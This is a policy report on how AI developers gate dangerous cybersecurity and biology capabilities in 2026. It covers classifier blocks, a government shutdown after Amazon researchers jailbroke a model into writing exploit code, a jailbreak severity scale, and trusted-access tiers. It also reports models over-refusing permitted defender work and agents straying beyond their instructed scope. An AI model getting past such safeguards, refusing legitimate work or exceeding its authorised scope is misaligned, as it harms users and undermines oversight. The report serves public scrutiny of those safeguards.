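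*Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters, though they were frustrating, and called the hidden limit the damaging part. Willison thought this was the first time Anthropic had announced such silent interventions. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic withdrew the hidden version within 48 hours. The system card's changelog for 11 June records that flagged requests would now fall back to an Opus model, as with the other blocks.

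Anthropic therefore kept the block on the subject but stopped concealing it. The critics' complaint was about trust, so it didn't depend on new evidence about the danger of faster AI development, and nobody had produced any. The public pressure seems to have improved the safeguard, since wrongly flagged users could now see the block and report the mistake.

### The June shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way around Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of their report and reacted quickly.

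*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The directive took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone and left its other models running.

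The government's reasons are harder to establish than Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter cited national security authorities but no specific concern, and officials had described the suspected jailbreak to the company only verbally. Willison observed that the best behind-the-scenes account he had seen, by Axios, relied heavily on anonymous sources close to one side or the other. Axios mentioned one possible solution, making sure that nobody could jailbreak the models, but added that this might be impossible.

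Much of the case for a suspension follows from Anthropic's own statements. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as a substantial risk in the wrong hands, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. When officials heard that somebody had bypassed the safeguards, they couldn't know immediately how many of those abilities the method unlocked. They had reason to act before finding out, because they could reverse a suspension later but not a cyberattack.

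This is a better argument for a short pause than for a ban based on nationality. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as well as a foreign criminal could, and Glasswing's foreign partners were using the model to repair their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and told companies to consider whether they need ways to check their users' nationality.

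Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It argued that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that were already public and that other companies' models could find without a bypass. It said that recalling products over findings like this would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

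Anthropic's later tests support the claim that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

However, Anthropic had a stake in the result, and it did not mention the exploit code in its first statement. It later described everything in the report as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". That description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own list of high-risk uses that Fable should block, which includes exploit development. The safeguard seems to have partly failed, though apparently without consequences this time.

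Mythos 5, the less restricted form, returned first. On 26 June the government approved access for a set of US organisations. Anthropic had vetted these customers and knew which country they were in, which it couldn't know about Fable's users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Department of Commerce, had examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the 19 days without Fable mostly gave the government time to review the safeguards, and the stricter classifier closed a fairly small gap.

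The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't measure how well the classifier would perform against the next one. The stricter classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but didn't publish a figure, so outsiders can't tell how much the fix disrupted users' work.

Anthropic also promised the government that it would give official testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It wanted the government to make such arrangements law and apply them equally to all leading developers.

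The directive's effect on foreign access lasted much longer than the shutdown. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only US organisations could use it, and the company was still negotiating with the government over access for foreign partners.

### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

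Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results.

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the jailbreak into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique?

The first question is whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything they didn't already have. If it doesn't, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else could find it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

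Amazon's report would probably also score zero, the bottom of Anthropic's scale, if Anthropic is right that many weaker models could do the same things. Yet its finding led the government to shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government might fairly object that Anthropic designed the scale just after losing three weeks of sales.

A deeper problem is that a jailbreak's severity is measured against what is already available. This baseline makes sense for estimating the extra harm a jailbreak causes, but it also means that a jailbreak of Fable is rated less severe whenever a rival releases a strong model with poor safeguards. Scaling policies that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival does have the same weakness.

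The draft also guards against lenient scoring by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it. They may raise it if they think it understates the danger, for instance when no quick fix exists.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic had promised to reduce false positives as soon as it could. A developer can do this by building a classifier that distinguishes harmless from harmful requests more accurately, without necessarily reducing safety. It can also narrow the safety margin and let a few more harmful requests through, or decide to allow something it used to block. Any of these changes could reduce the number of blocks, and Anthropic's announcements don't always distinguish between them.

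The first change came with a different model, Opus 5, which Anthropic released that summer. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company said it expected the model's cybersecurity classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable's. Users could search source code for flaws, but the classifiers still blocked exploit development and simulated attacks.

Anthropic had better evidence for placing lighter restrictions on Opus 5 than for most of the other steps. It had deliberately not trained the model on cybersecurity tasks. In tests, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained far behind at turning them into attacks, so it needed less restriction.

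Anthropic also began using Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8 to answer the biology requests that Fable blocked. Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on every life-science test that Anthropic ran, including by 10.2 percentage points on organic chemistry. People whose requests were blocked therefore got better answers, even though Anthropic hadn't changed which requests Fable blocked. Anthropic considered this acceptable because Opus 5 still struggled with long, independent research projects, where the company expected most of the biological danger.

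On 7 August Anthropic relaxed Fable's biology restrictions with a new classifier, which reduced fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could now ask Fable about their lab results or symptoms, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic used the blood-pressure drug captopril to show why such requests are hard to judge. Scientists developed it by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a request to isolate such a toxin might come from a drug company or a poisoner.

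To build the new classifier, Anthropic staff rewrote the rules for allowed and forbidden content, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. They then verified that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. This was the right thing to check, but Anthropic did not report how many harmful requests the old and new versions missed. It also changed what the 85% figure referred to, from biology-related fallbacks in August to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September.

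Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of its coding product will see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than with Fable 5. But the new system card says Anthropic widened the safety margin because the model had become better at cyberattacks. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, although they triggered more readily than those on Opus 5.

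Part of the 60% came from a rule change that let Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws, which Fable 5 could do only to a limited extent. In July Anthropic had wanted to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. It argued for allowing ordinary searches on the grounds that defenders gain more from knowing about a flaw than attackers do. That may well be true, but it applies best to flaws that somebody reports and fixes promptly, and Glasswing had already found far more flaws than maintainers could handle.

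Two outside organisations tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan attacked the safeguards with automated tools. Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. In June it had reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. That is a different standard, because a universal jailbreak could rate below critical on Anthropic's scale if it took great skill to use or gave attackers little they didn't already have.

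Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company says the safeguards are as robust as before.

| Step in 2026 | Reported change in blocking | Evidence that it was safe |
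|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 returns, 1 July | More false positives in coding, no figure | Over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked; CAISI tested the safeguards |
| Opus 5, summer | About 85% fewer cybersecurity interventions expected than on Fable 5 | Far behind Mythos 5 at developing exploits |
| New biology classifier, 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic verified that it still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research |
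| Fable 5.1, September | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session than Fable 5 | No critical jailbreak found in internal and outside tests |
| Fable 5.2, 9 November | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust |

If Fable 5 produced 100 cybersecurity interventions, a 60% cut would leave 40, and a second 60% cut would leave 16. The true figure may differ, because Anthropic measured the first cut in its coding product and the second across three products.

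None of these percentages measures how well the classifiers still stop harmful requests. In the invented example, the classifier with the wide margin blocked 20,097 requests, and a 60% cut would leave about 8,039. The new classifier could reach that total by stopping 99 harmful requests and 7,940 harmless ones, or by stopping only 40 harmful requests and 7,999 harmless ones. Harmful requests are so rare that missing most of them would hardly change the number of blocks, so testers can detect the difference only by deliberately attacking the classifier.

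The model behind the classifiers was also getting stronger. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in a test, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos 5.2 found. Anthropic had wanted to keep these kinds of flaws out of public reach in July. If Fable 5.2 lets people search source code as freely as Fable 5.1 did, anyone can now look for them, although the classifiers should still stop Fable from writing the exploit.

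Anthropic also offers the stronger form indirectly through Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests patches for a person to review. Claude Security has run on Mythos models since September, and any customer on Claude's enterprise plan can use it without the vetting that direct access requires. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that want to use Mythos itself for cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply.

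Anthropic also loosened its rule on keeping records, and here customers' wishes clearly played a part. In June it had said that 30-day retention was hurting its goodwill with customers but let it investigate jailbreaks. In September, citing customer feedback, it announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Automated monitoring would continue, but customers would keep the data in their own cloud storage, and by default their own staff would do any human review.

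This could protect privacy without giving up much safety if customers investigate their own employees as carefully as Anthropic would. But the system wasn't ready, and Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no retention in the meantime. It gave no evidence that the records had become less important since June. Until the new system reaches these customers, Anthropic won't have their records, which it had counted on to catch attacks spread over many requests.

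## Trusted access tiers for cybersecurity and biology

Fable's classifiers block the same requests for every user, whether a bank's security team or a criminal. A trusted access programme lets the security team identify itself and have some of the blocks lifted. OpenAI started one for cybersecurity in February 2026. Anthropic had one for its Opus and Sonnet models by the summer, and in October it merged that programme with Project Glasswing and let many more security teams apply for access to Mythos.

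### From application to removal

Both programmes check identity before approving anyone. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page updated in October, individuals need a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, and for the higher tiers they have to prove it, preferably with sources Anthropic can check independently, such as a public register. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

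Applicants must also secure their accounts, because vetted accounts are attractive targets for theft. OpenAI requires individual members to own a physical security key, a small device that completes the sign-in only on the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture credentials that would work there. Members can no longer sign in with passwords or with codes sent by email or text message. OpenAI warns that people who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may be unable to get their accounts back.

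After approving an applicant, the company can loosen two safeguards: classifiers outside the model that block some requests, and the model's own training to refuse others. The company can switch off a classifier for one customer without affecting anyone else. Changing what the model refuses usually means training another version, which is one reason OpenAI has released a series of models with "Cyber" in their names.

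On most business accounts, approval takes effect only after an administrator assigns the access to particular staff or projects. In OpenAI's coding app, Codex, users also have to turn on a setting that is off by default. These steps keep the looser safeguards from applying to work that doesn't need them.

Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data, so that it can monitor for misuse and its staff can review what automated systems flag. It makes an exception for organisations that already had permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention, as long as they use the programme internally. Anthropic will therefore have the fewest records for some of its least restricted customers.

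If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion". Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. The help page does not describe an appeal process.

### OpenAI's programme, from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) announced a pilot and $10 million in credits for defenders. The company was worried about the classifiers on its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, because the same request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer who wants to fix them or from someone who has stolen the code. A better classifier can't fully solve that problem, but knowing who the user is may help. OpenAI also expected other developers to offer similar models soon, some with downloadable weights, and wanted defenders to benefit first.

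In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, for users approved at the highest tier. VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders* reports that OpenAI was expanding the programme as a whole to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with the roughly 40 organisations getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic was withholding a whole model, whereas most people in OpenAI's programme were getting fewer refusals from models the public could already use.

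By May there were three levels: GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with the example of a user who asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a serious, already published flaw in common web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write the attack but offers to help detect and repair affected systems. With trusted access, the same model writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, and documents how to reduce the risk.

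The user then asks each model to run the attack against a live server. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to check which of the user's own systems might be exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber carries out the attack and retrieves basic information from a test machine. Approval for trusted access therefore lets a defender prove that a flaw is real, while approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber lets a professional tester attack a running system.

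OpenAI said it had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive, and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its safeguards for approved users still blocked stealing passwords, deploying malware and attacking other people's systems. The restriction on attacking other people's systems is hard to enforce, because a server's address doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack it. OpenAI acknowledged that widening access responsibly would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had authorisation.

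In June, OpenAI limited an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber to about 30 partners, according to CyberMaterial. On 10 August, OpenAI reorganised the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as investigating break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for simulated attacks and exploit development. Daybreak Red came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a rare measurement of what an access tier unlocks. The company wrote a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together, and counted how often each model complied.

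| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removed the classifiers from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but this made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused. This is reassuring about the lower tier, since someone who stole a Blue account would gain little help with the most advanced attacks. However, the test measured willingness to answer, using requests that all came from OpenAI, and doesn't show how much Blue helps an attacker with simpler work.

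GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November, and this time OpenAI was restricting a large increase in ability. In a test on Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, the model built working exploits for 948 flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had built them for 166 with the same research setup, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Shao (2026) adds in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework.

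The restriction therefore matters much more than it did in the spring. An outsider who got into GPT-6 Cyber would have a tool for attacking systems through flaws their owners don't yet know about, while GPT-5.5-Cyber would have given them only a version of a public model that refused fewer requests. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of Red customers, with the rest of Red to follow.

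By late November the main GPT-6 models and their Cyber versions stood as follows.

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

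In May, verified defenders got fewer refusals on OpenAI's newest general model. The programme has since grown in numbers, but by November people approved for Blue, its lower tier, got fewer refusals only on older models. On the newest ones, OpenAI treated them like everyone else. The company says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, and Shao reports that it was expanding early testing of Astra for defensive work. Individuals can't apply for Red.

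### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program previously had a single level of access and didn't cover Mythos. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 6 October, announced three tiers to replace it. Every tier includes the same models, among them Mythos 5.1 and, since November, Mythos 5.2. Moving up a tier changes only which requests the safeguards allow, whereas OpenAI's upper tier also includes different models.

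| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed work | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised attacks on computer systems, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
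| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Proof of a professional testing team or firm | Authority to test critical systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for review | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Red Team Access requires the most varied evidence. An established testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and supply a recent redacted contract, report or client reference. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a serious security programme and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand.

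Specialized Access is for a small group, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic says that most organisations running critical infrastructure don't need this tier. For example, a power company that wants to investigate suspicious activity on its network should apply for Defense Access. It would need Specialized Access only if its staff had to simulate dangerous attacks on the grid itself. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access.

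No tier allows denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data, physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, although malicious users can avoid this rule by not stating their intent.

The seat limits reduce the risk of leaks. In the earlier invented example, 200 organisations with 100 users each would produce 20 leaks a year. With 25 users each, the expected number falls to five. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator counts as a user, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses the programme's access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. Defense Access has no default cap, so a large company could give thousands of people access to Mythos, though with more of its safeguards in place.

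Security rules for the lowest tier tighten on 15 December 2026. Members currently need multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides a password. After that date they will need a form that resists fake login pages, and Anthropic will stop allowing long-lived API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends instead of a password, and anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. Members must already replace their keys at least every seven days, but a thief can do a lot of damage in a week. Anthropic instead recommends a system in which a program proves its identity and receives temporary credentials.

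These rules address some of what went wrong with Mythos Preview, which a private Discord group reached partly through a contractor's access. The two upper tiers also require background checks, company accounts and devices that the organisation controls. Anthropic relies on the organisation to attest that many of these measures are in place. Its developer platform can automatically verify some settings, such as how soon an API key expires, but not whether an employer did a careful background check.

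### Giving customers the patch without the model

Most organisations don't have a team of professional testers, and many would rather receive a list of repairs than direct a powerful model themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is also safer. The greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep trying prompts to steer the model towards an attack. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less control over what the model does.

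Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, gives customers Mythos's findings and suggested fixes but doesn't let them ask Mythos to write an exploit. Customers who want help applying a fix have to use models they already have access to.

Under the October rules, outside companies can offer something similar to their own customers, but each service needs separate approval. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements.

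- In a managed service, the security firm's staff use Claude and review the results before the customer sees them.
- In a constrained product, customers use software that runs Claude in the background, but they can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts these only for defensive work and requires data retention.
- In an unconstrained product, customers could prompt the model themselves. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for these.

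OpenAI has a similar partner programme, whose members include Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that access stays with the partner, not the customer. A hospital could hire one of these firms to test its network with a Cyber model without having to qualify for access itself.

I think output-only access is the most promising idea in either programme, because it gives defenders most of the benefit and withholds the flexibility that attackers need. But the output can itself be dual use, since a list of serious flaws helps whoever holds it. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a repository. A dishonest customer could scan a popular open-source program and ask a less restricted model to build an exploit from the results, though this would be harder than asking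 Mythos for the exploit directly, particularly as Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in building exploits.

Partners also become targets. If one firm serves 500 hospitals, Anthropic has to vet one organisation instead of 500, which should allow a more careful check. But an attacker who broke into that firm might get both the model and details of its customers' weaknesses.

### Biology

The biology programmes use the same principle. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, and OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. Approval in one field doesn't carry over to the other, since the Cyber Verification Program leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place at every tier. A university whose security staff have Red Team Access would still need separate approval for its virologists.

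Access decisions may have to rely more on vetting applicants in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show that a system's owner authorised the test, but no equivalent owner can authorise research on a virus. It helps for a company to check that an applicant works at a genuine laboratory and has a genuine project, but some of the people best able to misuse the answers would also pass the laboratory check.

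Output-only access is also harder to arrange in biology than in cybersecurity. A software patch is usually safer to hand over than the exploit it prevents, but a biologist who asks for a modified protein or virus wants the design itself, and in the worst cases the design is the hazard. Cancelling the researcher's account won't recover a design that has already left the system. A record of safe use in cybersecurity would therefore be only partial evidence for loosening a biology tier.

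### Whether the tiers hold

Anthropic warned in October that Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because so many organisations had applied. It gives qualified applicants a lower tier of access while they wait. A testing firm can analyse malware at that tier, but it may not be able to do the work its clients are paying for.

Legitimate users also still run into blocks after they join. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from leading models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for approved specialists, refused more than 40% of the advanced requests in the August test. Researchers complained, and OpenAI trained the model's successor to refuse less. On its help page, Anthropic tells members to expect some refusals of permitted work while it refines its safeguards.

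OpenAI's 95% completion rate shows that the company responded to those complaints, but not that the response was safe, because a model that agreed to everything would score 100%. To judge the change, outsiders would also need to know how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests that it should refuse even from approved users, such as requests to attack someone else's server.

The benefits of wider access are better quantified. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report. The count comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. But Anthropic (2026) concedes that the project hasn't reduced cyber risk enough, which is consistent with the slow pace of repairs.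 Glasswing's members were a small, carefully chosen group, so no one can predict from these figures how thousands of less closely vetted users will behave.

The most important job of a trusted access programme is to keep dishonest people out, but the companies' programme pages don't show whether this is happening. Neither Anthropic's help page nor OpenAI's overview of Daybreak gives the number of members, rejected applications, confirmed abuses or removals. Even a count of removals would be ambiguous, because a low number could result from effective vetting or from monitoring that misses abuse.

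A more useful test would be to hire people to apply with false credentials and count how many succeed. If the check caught a dishonest applicant four times out of five, a person who applied ten times with a new identity each time would have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of getting in at least once. The seven-day wait would delay them by only about two months. Checking physical documents helps mainly by making new identities harder to create, and a company that keeps records of earlier applications can check whether the same person submitted several of them.

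Vetting doesn't stop an honest user's agent from going beyond its instructions, so in August OpenAI encouraged members to run its models in isolated environments and have an automated reviewer check risky actions before they are carried out. OpenAI has since trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope researchers set, according to its *GPT‑6 Cyber*. A penetration tester would want this even if they weren't worried about catastrophe, because an agent that moves from the client's network into a supplier's could get the tester sued or prosecuted.

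### Who chooses the defenders

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power. Security firms used to compete mostly on people, data and infrastructure, and now also compete on access to models. If two firms bid for the same contract and only one has Red Team Access, the AI company may have decided who wins. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell their own security products, so some of the firms they vet are potential competitors as well as customers.

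OpenAI made "Democratizing cyber defense" the first of five pillars in its April action plan. It also promised to use objective identity checks to avoid arbitrary gatekeeping, according to a summary of its April announcement, *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*. Its Daybreak overview states that a purchase or contract doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic says it wants to extend Mythos-level defence to as many defenders as it safely can, and it publishes fairly detailed entry conditions.

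These answers are convincing for the lower tiers. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply for Defense Access and should hear back in two days. An applicant can prove that they meet most of the conditions, and the company has little reason to turn away an honest applicant.

They are weaker in the highest tiers. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which gives it a lot of discretion and probably favours large firms. Its overview doesn't explain how it chooses organisations for GPT-6 Cyber. At Anthropic, newcomers to Specialized Access have to show that Red Team Access is inadequate for their work, whereas Glasswing's members transfer from the earlier programme. Government involvement gives Anthropic a second opinion, but it also gives officials a say in which private companies get the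 best tools.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software may lose out for a different reason. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is a practical response to a dual-use ability. But he points out that large companies depend on open-source projects that have no security budget, and whose maintainers must deal with whatever the new tools find. AI companies have offered money and services. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, and OpenAI advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders generally on its *Daybreak* page. Maintainers can also apply for Defense Access. None of this gives volunteers more time to check reports, so paying people to review and fix flaws may do more good than approving another account.

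Competition limits the companies' power to some extent. Google now offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity guardrails, through a programme called Fairwind, so a firm that one developer rejects can try another. That protects the firm better than the public, because a dishonest applicant can also try all three. The companies could reduce that risk by sharing warnings about confirmed abuse, but then a mistaken rejection by one might exclude an honest firm from every programme. An independent appeals body would be a sensible safeguard, especially for small firms that can't withstand a delay.

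## GPT-5.6: a release to customers approved by the US government

Trusted access programmes mostly leave AI companies to decide which customers to trust. But in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 models only to customers the government had approved. OpenAI would have preferred a wide release but agreed. About 20 organisations got the models on 26 June, and the public got them 13 days later.

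### The June executive order

The US government was already testing some models before their release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. It sets out four steps.

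- Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cybersecurity tasks, and set a threshold.
- A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
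- The developer and the government can choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

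The threshold also covers only cybersecurity. A model that could help somebody design a virus but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't qualify.

The order's section on model releases says that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order leaves government agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's decision couldn't sue under it.

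### The limited preview

The framework didn't exist yet when GPT-5.6 was ready. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the release with Sam Altman on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

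Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information quoted by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In public, OpenAI described the partners more mildly, as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI said it sent the government names and received feedback. If OpenAI admitted only the customers that officials accepted, the feedback was in effect an approval.

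OpenAI hadn't named any of the roughly 20 customers when the preview began, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne. The customers could use the models through OpenAI's API and Codex and, according to Quartz (2026), through Amazon's Bedrock service.

The preview covered Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use. All three models had improved at cybersecurity, but the case for holding back the two smaller ones was probably much weaker than for Sol.

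Even Sol fell short of the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the level that calls for the strictest treatment under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, Sol found bugs and some of the parts needed for an attack, but it didn't combine them into a complete working exploit without help. On another test, ExploitBench, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text.

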